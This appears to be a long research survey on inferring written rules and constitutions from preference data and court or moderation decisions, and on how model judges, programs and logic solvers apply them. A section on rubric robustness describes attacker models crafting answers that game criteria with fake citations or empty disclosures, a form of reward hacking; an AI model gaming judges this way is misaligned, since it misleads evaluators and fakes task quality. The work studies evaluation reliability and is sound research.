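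The datasets often conflicted. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while annotators for two of the other datasets disliked them. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request, correctly, and the other complied. An operator who merged these datasets and asked for one rule could get a compromise that none of the groups had followed.

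Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%. Its scores on other abilities such as maths and following instructions did not change reliably. This gives operators stronger evidence than a correlation would, because the researchers changed the data that a description had picked out and the trained model changed as expected. The result still doesn't establish why the LMArena users voted as they did.

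People can only express a preference about something that differs between the answers they are shown. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with diverse values, so its answers differed in content. An induced rule can therefore reflect how the answers were generated as much as what people wanted.

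For this reason, rules against rare harms are especially likely to be missed. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons annotators gave for choosing between answers with what people in a survey said AI systems should do in general. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the survey statements, and words related to safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%. If the cycling forum's assistant never drafts a dangerous reply about brakes, the operator's choices will contain no evidence of a rule against such replies, however strongly the operator believes in it.

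### What a written profile leaves out

An induced rule is shorter than the examples behind it, so it may lose some of what they contain. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings and write a profile of the values that might explain them, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, then predicted the same person's other ratings from the profile. For comparison, the researchers trained versions of Gemma that received the original ratings, the person's demographic details, or nothing about the person.

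The measure is the drop in prediction error. If the model gives probability $p$ to the rating that the person actually chose, its loss on that rating is $-\log p$, which is small when the model was confident and right. Let $L(g)$ be the average loss on held-out ratings when the model receives information $g$ about the person, and $L(\varnothing)$ the loss when it receives none. The usable information in $g$ is

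$$I(g) = L(\varnothing) - L(g)$$

and the share that a profile preserves is $I(\text{profile}) / I(\text{examples})$. Suppose the loss is 0.60 with no information, 0.50 with the examples and 0.53 with the profile. The examples are then worth 0.10 and the profile 0.07, so the profile has preserved 70%.

Sorensen and colleagues found that profiles preserved more than 70% of the useful information in the raters' examples on all four of their large datasets, which covered hate speech, toxicity, moral judgments and American political opinions. In the moral dataset, each "rater" was a stated value or duty, not a person. The original examples predicted ratings best. Profiles predicted them better than demographic details did, except on political opinions, where party affiliation is very informative.

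The missing share, up to 30%, is a share of the improvement in prediction, so it doesn't mean that the profile gets 30% of ratings wrong. A system that follows the profile is somewhat less accurate because of the loss. For an audit, the loss matters more when the profile is only a description and the system keeps using the examples, because an operator who approves the profile then approves only part of what the model learned. The loss is also an average, so it could be concentrated in one kind of case, such as jokes about a particular group.

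The models may account for some of the loss. Profiles written by the smaller Gemma models did not improve predictions on the toxicity data, but those written by Gemini did, so a newer model might preserve more information. Some loss can also occur because the predicting model makes poor use of a sound description.

The wording of the profiles influenced the predictions in sensible ways. Sorensen and colleagues took pairs of profiles that led to different predictions for the same question and asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. In one pair, for a question about whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, one profile put the collective good first and the other put individual liberty first. A reader can easily tell which profile made "moral" the likely answer. Gemini matched the profiles correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, though the researchers had picked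 the pairs whose predictions differed most.

The number of rules a group needs varies with the subject. When Sorensen and colleagues assigned every rater to one of two shared profiles, they preserved 60% of the usable information on toxicity and 51% on political opinions. Eight shared profiles did about as well as individual ones. The two toxicity profiles differed mainly in sensitivity to offensive language. Small sets of profiles preserved much less information on hate speech and moral judgments. A community with several moderators might therefore need only a few written norms on one subject but many more on another.

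### When a rule predicts a choice but is not the reason for it

None of these results shows that people used the rules that predict their choices. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other offers help, names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. The annotators preferred the longer answer.

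The annotators wrote that they chose based on tone, because they found the shorter answer a little snarky and the request for English dismissive. A proposer might well infer instead that people prefer complete and detailed answers. The tone rule and the detail rule both predict this choice, but they conflict when a long answer is rude or a short one is kind. The detail rule has the same fault as the account-age rule in the forum example, which matches the removals but isn't the reason for any of them.

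In the Community Alignment data, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often than others. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability had nothing to do with most of the questions, so people apparently disliked the irrelevant material. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The rule "avoid environmental topics" predicts these judgments well, but a model that learned it instead of the reason behind them would avoid sustainability even when a user asked about it.

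The way researchers select pairs can also produce a false reason for the annotators' choices. Findeis and colleagues studied annotators from one region who ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high. They generated constitutions from 30 pairs in which these annotators had chosen Mistral-7b's answer, and the constitutions raised agreement from 58% to 77%. The principles suggested that the group liked concise answers. But Mistral-7b wrote the winning answer in every pair, so any habit of that model would have predicted the choices, whether or not the annotators cared about it. Pairs in which the group rejected Mistral-7b would help separate the two explanations.

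Findeis and colleagues accept that their method can't establish causes. They call a constitution a "lossy" compression because a few principles simplify the decisions behind the choices and can't reproduce them all. They also say a constitution is rarely unique, since quite different ones may reproduce the same choices equally well. In their runs on the original AlpacaEval choices, for example, three of the six constitutions included a principle favouring wordy or redundant answers, although one AlpacaEval constitution favoured concise ones. They warn that somebody could pick whichever explanation of a demographic group's choices suits a prejudice, and their software displays a caution every time it produces a constitution.

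They defend principles that only predict people's choices, because such principles can still expose a bias. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and matched the human choice in about 57% of them. Hardly any annotators would say they followed that principle, and longer answers may have won because they contained more information. But a model trained on those choices may still learn to be long-winded. Movva and colleagues similarly argue that a model can learn the features they identify even if those features didn't cause the choices.

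This defence works if the operator wants to know what a model might learn from a set of examples, because a predictive rule is useful evidence of that even if nobody had it in mind. But if the operator wants to know what norm the examples were meant to convey, an equally accurate rule may misstate it. Even if the induced constitution shows no harmful bias, the data may contain some, since Findeis and colleagues say that their method, Inverse Constitutional AI, is very unlikely to find every harmful bias. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and that Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena users' tendency to vote against refusals.

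### Asking people for their reasons

Some preference datasets include annotators' explanations, which can serve as a partial check on the recovered features. For 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues had a model judge whether each annotator's explanation matched any of the four or so features active in that pair. The model found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four features chosen at random from the inactive ones, so the features are clearly related to the reasons people give. Some of the mismatches probably occurred because the explanations were often brief and because people do not always know why they chose something.

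Bell and colleagues' system turns annotators' written reasons for their choices into general principles, groups similar ones and keeps those that best predict the choices. These principles make up half of a ten-principle constitution, and the other half comes from a survey of what people want from AI in general. Of 51 people who compared this constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 personally preferred the new one.

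We can learn little from that result about whether the written reasons helped. Many participants mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and those concerns are much more common in the survey statements than in the reasons. Another 50 people, who rated the principles one at a time, showed no clear overall preference and rated the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI as somewhat fairer. Bell and colleagues concede that the principles remain underdetermined even with written reasons.

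When nobody has recorded the reasons for a preference, a model can suggest a wider range of possible ones. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar et al., 2026) has several model personas debate why one piece of creative writing might be better than another, and derives principles from their arguments. Averaged across tasks on two benchmarks, this method predicted human preferences better than earlier methods based on principles. Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions. A wider range of reasons is less likely to omit the true one, but the reasons still come from the personas and not from the people who made the choices.

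A related risk is that a rule fits everything a person has chosen because it would fit any competent answer. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this for personal writing style in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*. Their system reads a user's texts and proposes a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. It keeps only criteria that hold across those texts, or across all of them in the strictest setting. The researchers then train the proposer to write rubrics that score the user's real text above imitations by other models. "Writes clearly" would hold across the user's texts but would not help distinguish them from the imitations. They report that the trained proposer's rubrics reliably identify text that suits the user and generalise across users and tasks. However, a criterion can distinguish a person's writing without describing something the person values,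 as a habitual spelling mistake would.

The most direct remedy is to show people the inferred reasons and let them make corrections. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. A language model listed reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, and the system condensed these into ten dimensions for each topic, such as privacy for dilemmas and emotional depth for films. These dimensions predicted people's choices more accurately than ten random directions in the same embeddings, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

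Each participant made 20 choices. After every choice, some participants saw three inferences about what they liked or disliked, and could keep or remove each one. Others could move each inference along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table compares a model that used these corrections with one that learned from the choices alone. A positive preference score means people favoured the summary of their tastes from the model that used their corrections.

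| Subject and kind of correction | Change in accuracy on held-out choices | Preference for the corrected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is also when the most rules still fit those choices. But in the keep-or-remove condition for films, people clearly preferred the corrected summary even though the corrections did not improve the predictions. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy after retuning the model, while participants judged summaries from the original settings, so the accuracy and preference results don't describe exactly the same model. Still, an operator who recognises an induced rule as right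 may be endorsing an attractive description of the norm, and should also check the rule against decisions that the proposer has not seen.

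## What happens when different models apply the same written rule

A constitution can predict choices only when something applies it. In the Inverse Constitutional AI experiments, GPT-4o read the list of principles, decided which ones mattered for each pair of answers, and picked an answer. An operator who approves the wording of the list has not approved those decisions, and another model may make them differently.

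### Why a list of principles does not give a verdict

Clifford and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The proposer writes the principles. The annotator applies each principle separately to each pair of answers and votes for answer A, answer B, or "not applicable". The executor turns the votes, or the text of the principles, into a final choice. One model often fills all three roles, so it is easy to overlook how much it decides after writing the principles.

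For a principle $P$ and $n$ pairs, let $v_i$ be the annotator's vote on pair $i$ and $y_i$ the person's choice. Coverage is the share of pairs to which the principle applies, and accuracy is the share of those on which it matches the person:

$$\text{cov}(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[v_i \ne \text{N/A}] \qquad \text{acc}(P) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[v_i = y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[v_i \ne \text{N/A}]}$$

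If executors $E$ and $E'$ choose $\hat{y}_i^{E}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{E'}$, their agreement is the share of pairs on which they choose the same answer, right or wrong:

$$\text{Agr}(E, E') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i^{E} = \hat{y}_i^{E'}]$$

Suppose the cycling forum's help assistant drafts two replies to a rider who asks whether his worn brake pads will last another week. Draft A is long and stiff, and tells him not to ride until he replaces them. Draft B says in two friendly lines that he will probably be fine. The forum's constitution has three principles, and the operator's past choices show how accurate each one is.

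| Principle | Accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the reply that warns of danger | 80% | A |
| Choose the shorter reply | 60% | B |
| Choose the friendlier reply | 58% | B |

A majority vote among the principles picks draft B. A priority order, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks draft A. The list is compatible with both methods because it doesn't specify whether two weak reasons outweigh a strong one. If the principles err independently, the odds favour A by about 2 to 1, because the first principle gives odds of 4 to 1 for A and the other two together give only about 2 to 1 for B. If the first principle were 65% accurate, the odds would slightly favour B.

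Changing the annotator model can also change the verdict. If another model rates both drafts as friendly enough and marks the third principle "not applicable", the vote is tied. Clifford and colleagues' software breaks ties in favor of the answer labeled A, so the advice about the brakes would depend on the order of the drafts.

### How often executors disagree

Clifford and colleagues measured these effects on three collections of human choices: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They used six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, to write principles and vote on pairs. The system built a list of 30 principles from each model's candidates, adding at each step the one that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs.

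Five executors then applied the lists to held-out pairs. A model judge read the principles and both answers and picked an answer. The other four were a majority vote, a priority order, a single decision tree and LightGBM, which combines many small trees. These four used only the annotator's votes. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations of model and collection, for the original principles and for a refined set.

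| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with the judge, original | Agreement with the judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

On the original principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs, which is not very high, since coin tosses would agree half the time. The executors differ more than their accuracies alone suggest. It follows from the other figures that the judge was right and the majority vote wrong on about 15% of all pairs, and the reverse was true on about 11%. With the refined principles, their accuracies were almost equal, so an operator who switched executors would see hardly any change in the overall score,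 even though more than a fifth of the verdicts would change.

Requiring an executor to be readable by people also affects which rules the executor can express. A decision tree is easy to follow for any single case, but Clifford and colleagues prove that it needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ end points to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number $d$ of principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 end points, whereas a priority order over the same principles needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to let a few principles override the rest, even if the operator's norm doesn't work that way.

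On Chatbot Arena, majority-vote accuracy fell once a list had more than 20 to 30 principles, because weaker principles outvoted better ones. When a majority vote decides the verdict, a principle that an operator adds for one kind of case can therefore change verdicts on others.

### Rewriting principles that executors read differently

The refined principles come from ICAI+, a procedure that changes only how the proposer writes the list:

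1. The proposer suggests candidates from pairs of answers, as in the original algorithm.
2. The annotator tries each candidate on up to 100 training pairs.
3. The system drops a candidate early if it covers too few pairs (under 2% or 4%, depending on the model and collection) or matches too few of the human choices (under 55% or 60%).
4. If a candidate passes but its accuracy is still below 65% or 70%, the proposer sees pairs that it got right and wrong, and rewrites it. The new version goes back to step 2.
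5. The process stops when 50 principles have survived.

Without this procedure, many of the principles applied to almost no pairs. ICAI+ shifts the list towards broader principles, though step 3 could also remove a sound rule about a rare case.

The rewriting prompt asks for conditions and exceptions. On AlpacaEval, an original list included "Select the response that uses more specific hashtags", which rarely applies. A refined list included a rule to prefer concrete details about features, except when the prompt asks for brevity. With that exception written down, the executor doesn't have to decide between detail and brevity itself, which is probably why refinement raised agreement. Filtering can't account for the whole improvement, because majority votes over rewritten principles were more accurate than majority votes over principles that were only filtered.

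### When two models read one principle differently

The annotator's votes also depend on the model. Clifford and colleagues had all six models vote using the same 60 original principles. Pairs of models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both applied it, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but its detailed results list that figure for refined principles.) One model run twice on the same principles voted the same way 80.5% of the time.

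Different models disagreed with each other on about 28% of votes, and a single model disagreed with itself on about 20%. Most of the instability would therefore remain even if the operator never changed models. The instruction in the annotator's prompt to pick a side when uncertain may contribute to it. The choice of model also matters. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, about as often as one model agrees with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with each of the others only 65% to 67% of the time. The figures for individual pairs are rough because they come from only three collections.

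Refinement had little effect on agreement. Agreement on votes rose to 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%. An exception such as "unless the prompt requests brevity" specifies what the executor should do when two aims conflict, but it also gives annotators another phrase to interpret.

Other work suggests that a good list of criteria can transfer between models. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a bank of about 1,000 criteria by asking a model what distinguishes the better answer from the worse one in each pair, with extra attention to close calls. They then gave the fixed bank to five judge models of different sizes and from different makers. On RubricBench, a set of answer pairs whose surface features often mislead judges, the judges scored 77.4% to 82.8% with the bank and 55.2% to 63.7% without it.

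That success depends on the criteria's weights as well as their wording. For each prompt, a small trained network picks six criteria and gives each a weight. When Sun and colleagues kept the same six criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. An operator who read only the criteria would not see the weights, which account for most of the improvement. Similar scores also don't imply similar verdicts. With the bank, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each got about 80% of pairs right, so they could have agreed on anywhere from 60% of pairs to nearly all of them. Human-written criteria scored 83.1%, almost the same as the bank, but on 26.8% of pairs one was right and the other was wrong. In one of those pairs, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement. Under the bank's criteria, an answer that listed suggestions beat one that supplied the revised text,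 because no criterion covered whether the answer did the task.

### Accuracy that comes from the judge

The model judge did better than the majority vote on the original principles, but this may have little to do with how faithfully it followed them. Clifford and colleagues point out that a judge can ignore a useless principle, guess what a vague one was meant to say, add criteria that the list omits and settle conflicts by its own preferences. A majority vote can't do any of these things. The wording of the judge's prompt encourages this freedom, since the judge has to decide which response is "better overall" in light of the principles. When the principles improved, the majority vote gained almost 4 points and the judge gained 1, as we would expect if the judge had already been making up for gaps in the list.

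An operator can check for this by running the judge without the list, as Findeis and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, included this control when they tested rubrics for model judges. They used three judges and two ways of asking for a verdict. In five of the six combinations, judges with no rubric averaged 68.7% accuracy on held-out preferences. With the best version of the researchers' own induced rubric they averaged 68.5%, and with its first version 65.1%, so neither version added any accuracy. (In the sixth combination, one judge often failed to give a usable answer without a rubric.)

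### Four tests for a rubric

Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six sources on four collections of preferences. Inverse Constitutional AI and three of the other methods work from people's choices:

- AutoRule extracts rules from the reasoning that a model writes out about the choices.
- Auto-Rubric builds a layered rubric from only a few pairs.
- CritiQ looks for reusable criteria, and its makers designed it for judging the quality of training data.

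AgentEval starts from a description of the task instead. The sixth source is PReMISE itself. It prompts a model to list 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each pair, merges thousands of these differences into broader criteria, and keeps 20.

The researchers tested four properties of a rubric. One is whether each criterion is well formed, for instance whether it measures one thing and has a clear scope. Another is reliability, which includes how closely three judge models agree when they score with the rubric (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A third is how well a judge using the rubric predicts human preferences.

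The fourth is how easily an answer can earn a high score while defeating the purpose of a criterion. For example, if a criterion requires claims to rest on evidence, an answer can include technical terms and what look like citations but no real support. To test this, an attacking model reads the criterion and writes 500 such answers. A judge scores them, and a verifying model that cannot see the scores decides whether each high-scoring answer is a cheat. The fool rate is the share of the 500 answers that score at least 7 out of 10 and that the verifier calls cheats.

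| Source of the rubric | Well formed (out of 5) | Agreement between judges | Accuracy on preferences | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.4 | 0.56 | 67.5% | 52% |
| AutoRule | 2.1 | 0.51 | 68.2% | 50% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.9 | 0.32 | 68.7% | 30% |
| CritiQ | 4.4 | 0.36 | 68.1% | 44% |
| AgentEval | 3.4 | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 4.2 | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46% |

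No source is best on every measure. Auto-Rubric has the highest accuracy and the lowest fool rate, but also the lowest agreement between judges. Its low fool rate is less impressive than it looks because, on one collection, its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average, which Roy and colleagues think left the attacker little to exploit.

Agreement between judges was a poor guide to whether a rubric was sound. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, judges using the criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI had high agreement (0.81), but 69% of the attacks on those criteria succeeded. Different models can read a criterion the same way and all be fooled by the same attack. If an operator has three models apply the forum's rule and they agree, that shows the wording is clear to those models, but not that it expresses the norm.

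Roy and colleagues then tried two fixes to their own rubric. The first drops criteria that distinguish the answers but don't reliably favour the one people preferred. Length, for example, differs in many pairs, but the longer answer may win only half the time. Dropping these criteria raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, roughly back to the level of a judge with no rubric, but lowered the score for how well-formed the criteria were from 4.2 to 3.8 and agreement from 0.53 to 0.50.

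The second repair rewrites criteria. Given answers that a criterion wrongly rewarded or rejected, a model proposes edits of seven fixed kinds, such as limits on when the criterion applies, caps on the score and clauses that name what not to reward. The system accepts an edit only if it lowers the fool rate on separate test data without making the judges less reliable there. In the final audit, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the reliability condition, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488.

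A marketer on the forum might write "full disclosure: I love this shop", which sounds like a disclosure but reveals nothing. An added clause could say that a disclosure counts only if it names the payment or the relationship, but more than a third of the attacks on the repaired rubric still succeeded. The exact figures also depend on the verifying model. Three people checked 42 of its decisions and found that it had wrongly called 6 of 22 answers cheats and missed 3 of 19 real cheats.

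### Replacing the judge with code

If models interpret the same written rule differently, an operator could have a program apply it instead. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate written criteria into Python functions. Each function scores an answer on one criterion, and the program adds up the scores. The program gives the same answer the same score every time. The fastest set of programs ran 192 times faster than a model judge.

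A model also interprets written criteria when it translates them into a program. Each model wrote three versions of the program for each of three benchmarks, with different text-analysis tools available for each version. The nine programs for judging arguments all started from the same 14 criteria, but they picked the better argument in anywhere from 67% to 91% of 94 pairs. On medical answers, the programs scored 40% to 53%, so several did worse than guessing.

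The best program in each group beat a model judge that read the criteria in English, but picking the best of nine after seeing the results overstates the programs' advantage. The comparison also depends heavily on the judge. On the arguments, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was right 65% of the time when it answered yes or no on each criterion, and 90% when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10. Much of the gap comes from ties, which count as misses and occurred in 17 pairs with yes-or-no answers but only one with scores. The answer format is therefore part of the executor, and readers can't detect its effect from the criteria, however they are worded.

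Reading a program's code shows what it measures in place of the criterion. GPT-5.5's function for "cogency" awards points for having at least 40 words, for words such as "because" and "therefore", and for sharing vocabulary with the question. A bad argument can have all of these. The function also searches for strings of letters instead of whole words, so "also" or "person" counts as the conclusion marker "so" and earns the text 2 of the 10 points. Dhole and colleagues found that a function by Claude declared a maximum of 20 points although its parts add up to 19. Reading a model judge's instructions would not reveal faults like these. However, Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the programs' checks without writing better answers, and they did not test whether people can understand the programs.

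### Leaving only the facts to the model

Another approach has a model read the case and a program do the reasoning. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to translate each written policy into formal logic once. For every new question, a model that isn't given the policy fills in a form with the relevant facts, such as the weight of a bag or the passenger's route. A program called a solver then works out the verdict from the rules and the facts.

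The table compares this approach with giving the model the whole policy and asking for the answer. It covers the largest and smallest of the four models tested.

| Policy | GPT-OSS 120B, alone | GPT-OSS 120B, with solver | Granite 8B, alone | Granite 8B, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Basketball transfers and salaries | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
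| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The solver also makes verdicts less sensitive to wording. When the researchers reworded the airline questions in six ways, for example by adding distractions or a frustrated tone, GPT-OSS scored 27% alone and 98% with the solver.

The tax results show the danger of applying a faulty translation consistently. All four models scored 31% with the solver, with identical scores at each level of difficulty. The logic program is most likely wrong or incomplete and gives every model the same wrong answers. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. An auditor who relied on agreement between models would have passed the tax program.

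Formal rules let an operator check for problems that prose can hide. For 94 of the 300 airline questions, the solver found two or three permitted answers because the rules did not make clear which of several bags counts as the free one. The researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest result. A model judge would have picked one answer, and the operator would not have learned from it that the policy allowed others. Operators can also check a whole set of rules. Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, describe a restricted logic in which a computer can quickly determine whether an action is permitted and whether a set of policies is consistent. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) gives a method for checking that a property will still hold however someone later extends the policy. If the forum's rules were written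 in such a form, an operator could confirm that no post falls under both "remove" and "keep".

The model still makes mistakes when reading the facts. Granite recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic US route, which lowered the fee from $2,314 to $2,249. It also copied a business's receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and the tax was off by $1,956. An auditor can find these mistakes by comparing the form with the question, which is much easier than checking a model's whole chain of reasoning.

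The workplace policy is closer to what most moderators deal with, and the solver gave no consistent benefit on it. One message reminded staff that using vape pens before meetings breaks the rules. Granite flagged the mention of substances, and the system marked the message unsafe, even though its author was enforcing the policy. The policy's rules are simple, so nearly all the difficulty is in judging what a message means.

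The cycling forum would have the same problem if its form had a single field for "undisclosed interest", because the model that filled it in would already be deciding the case. Nair and colleagues suggest splitting up the extraction when criteria are subtle. The forum's form could have separate fields for whether the poster sells the product, whether anyone paid her, whether a relative owns the shop, and whether the post mentions any of this. Two models might still fill in the form differently, but the operator could see which fact they disagreed about.

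## Rules drawn from the decisions of courts, moderators and annotators

Courts, moderators and paid annotators usually work from an official text, such as a statute, a community's posted rules or a set of instructions. Researchers can compare an induced rule with that text, or with an expert's reading of it. Officials do not always enforce the text as written, which complicates the comparison.

### Chinese judgments with the statutes removed

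In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can work out the law from court judgments alone. They collected over 9 million civil and criminal cases from a public database, China Judgments Online, and grouped judgments that cite the same articles of law. A model then removed the cited articles and replaced the names of offences with descriptions, so that "theft" became "caused property loss to others". This left the facts, the procedure, the court's reasoning and the outcome. Each tested model read a set of 5 to 10 judgments and wrote rules that applied to more than half of them. Each rule had to state a condition, the legal consequence, and what a person may, must or must not do.

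Three graduate law students wrote the reference rules for 216 of these sets. Of the 1,132 rules, 711 are explicit: they come from the cited articles and apply to every case in the set. The other 421 are implicit and describe how most of the courts in a set used their discretion. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the models tested, to judge whether a model's rule was logically equivalent to a reference rule. They checked 114 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 97%.

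| Model and method | Explicit rules found | Implicit rules found | Share of its own rules that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted directly | 75% | 43% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted directly | 66% | 48% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with a verification loop | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 46% | 14% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untuned | 25% | 10% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned on other case sets | 84% | 51% | 70% |

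Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score of the models prompted directly, but more than a quarter of its rules matched nothing in the reference list. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between scores on explicit and implicit rules is likely to last longer, since Fan and colleagues trace it partly to the models' training. A model trained on Chinese statutes can recognise their phrasing in a judgment, whereas nobody has written the implicit rules down. The researchers therefore suggest that the implicit scores better indicate how a model would do in an unfamiliar field. A forum's unwritten norms are closer to implicit rules than to statutes.

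The students often disagreed about the implicit rules too. In a pilot on 20 case sets, Fan and colleagues divided the number of rules that two students shared by the number of different rules the two had written in total. This ratio was 0.87 to 0.90 for explicit rules and 0.55 to 0.57 for implicit ones. If two students' lists were equally long, each student found about 94% of the other's explicit rules but only about 72% of the other's implicit ones. Some rules counted as wrong may therefore be sound rules that another lawyer would have included.

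### Why the verification loop added wrong rules

The verification loop adapts the usual cycle of proposing and checking. It keeps each rule that applies to more than half of the cases, then asks the model for further rules not yet on the list. For DeepSeek-V3, this raised recall on both kinds of rule but lowered precision from 63% to 57%. The published percentages imply that the loop added roughly 200 correct rules and roughly 250 wrong ones across the 216 sets.

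The check probably let the wrong rules through because it tests only whether a rule applies to most of the cases. A truism such as "courts may be lenient towards defendants who cooperate" applies to nearly any set of criminal judgments. Each new round also starts after the model has already proposed its best rules. An operator who runs such a loop will miss fewer rules but have more bad ones to remove.

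Larger case sets had a similar effect. As the number of judgments in a set rose from 5 to 10, the models generally found more of the reference rules, but a smaller share of what they wrote was right. Fan and colleagues think the models wrote broader, less accurate rules when given more cases.

### An arson case

One set consists of judgments about arson. The students' list includes two explicit rules: endangering public safety by arson or explosion carries three to ten years in prison, and courts should normally adopt the prosecution's recommended sentence when the defendant pleads guilty. It also includes three implicit rules: surrendering and confessing reduces the sentence by 20% to 40%, compensating the victims and obtaining their forgiveness reduces it by 10% to 30%, and starting a fire near flammable material raises it.

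Given these judgments, the untuned Llama 3.2 3B generated three rules: careless drivers may bear more responsibility, people must pay their taxes in full and on time, and theft is prohibited. None concerns arson. All three closely follow sample rules included in the prompt to show the format. They are reasonable statements of law, so a reviewer who checked only whether each rule was correct might approve them. To catch the problem, the reviewer would have to check which judgments support each rule.

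Fan and colleagues then tuned the model on about 4,500 other case sets, with rules written by DeepSeek-R1. The model's new rules covered arson, guilty pleas, surrender and compensation, but some were too general. The rule on surrender allowed leniency but didn't give the 20% to 40% range, and no rule mentioned flammable surroundings.

The tuned model also got the main penalty wrong. Its rule set a prison term of up to three years, with three to ten years only for serious cases, whereas the students' rule sets three to ten years as the ordinary range. In a sample judgment from the paper, a man set fire to straw in the bedroom of a shared house after a personal dispute. The court found that the fire had no severe consequences, but still sentenced him to three and a half years. Under the tuned model's rule, the sentence would have been three years at most. A reader could easily miss this mistake,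 because the rest of the rule describes the right crime in the right terms.

### A separate rule for every post

Lu, Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, apply the idea of reading similar cases together to content moderation. Their system has three stages:

1. For each training post, the system retrieves similar posts with known verdicts. A small model, Qwen3-8B, learns to reason by comparing the post with them, and afterwards writes comparable cases of its own.
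2. A larger model, QwQ-32B, reads the post and the comparable cases and writes a rule.
3. The researchers tune the small model again, so that for a new post it produces a rule, a comparable case, its reasoning and a verdict.

The verdict is one of six categories, such as violence, gambling or harmless. The system reached an average F1 of 89.2 out of 100. The same small model reached 83.9 when Lu, Mou and Wu tuned it on reasoning without rules, and 84.7 when it learned from rules a model had written from one post at a time. The full system scored 68.0 on a second dataset, compared with 61.6 for ordinary tuning.

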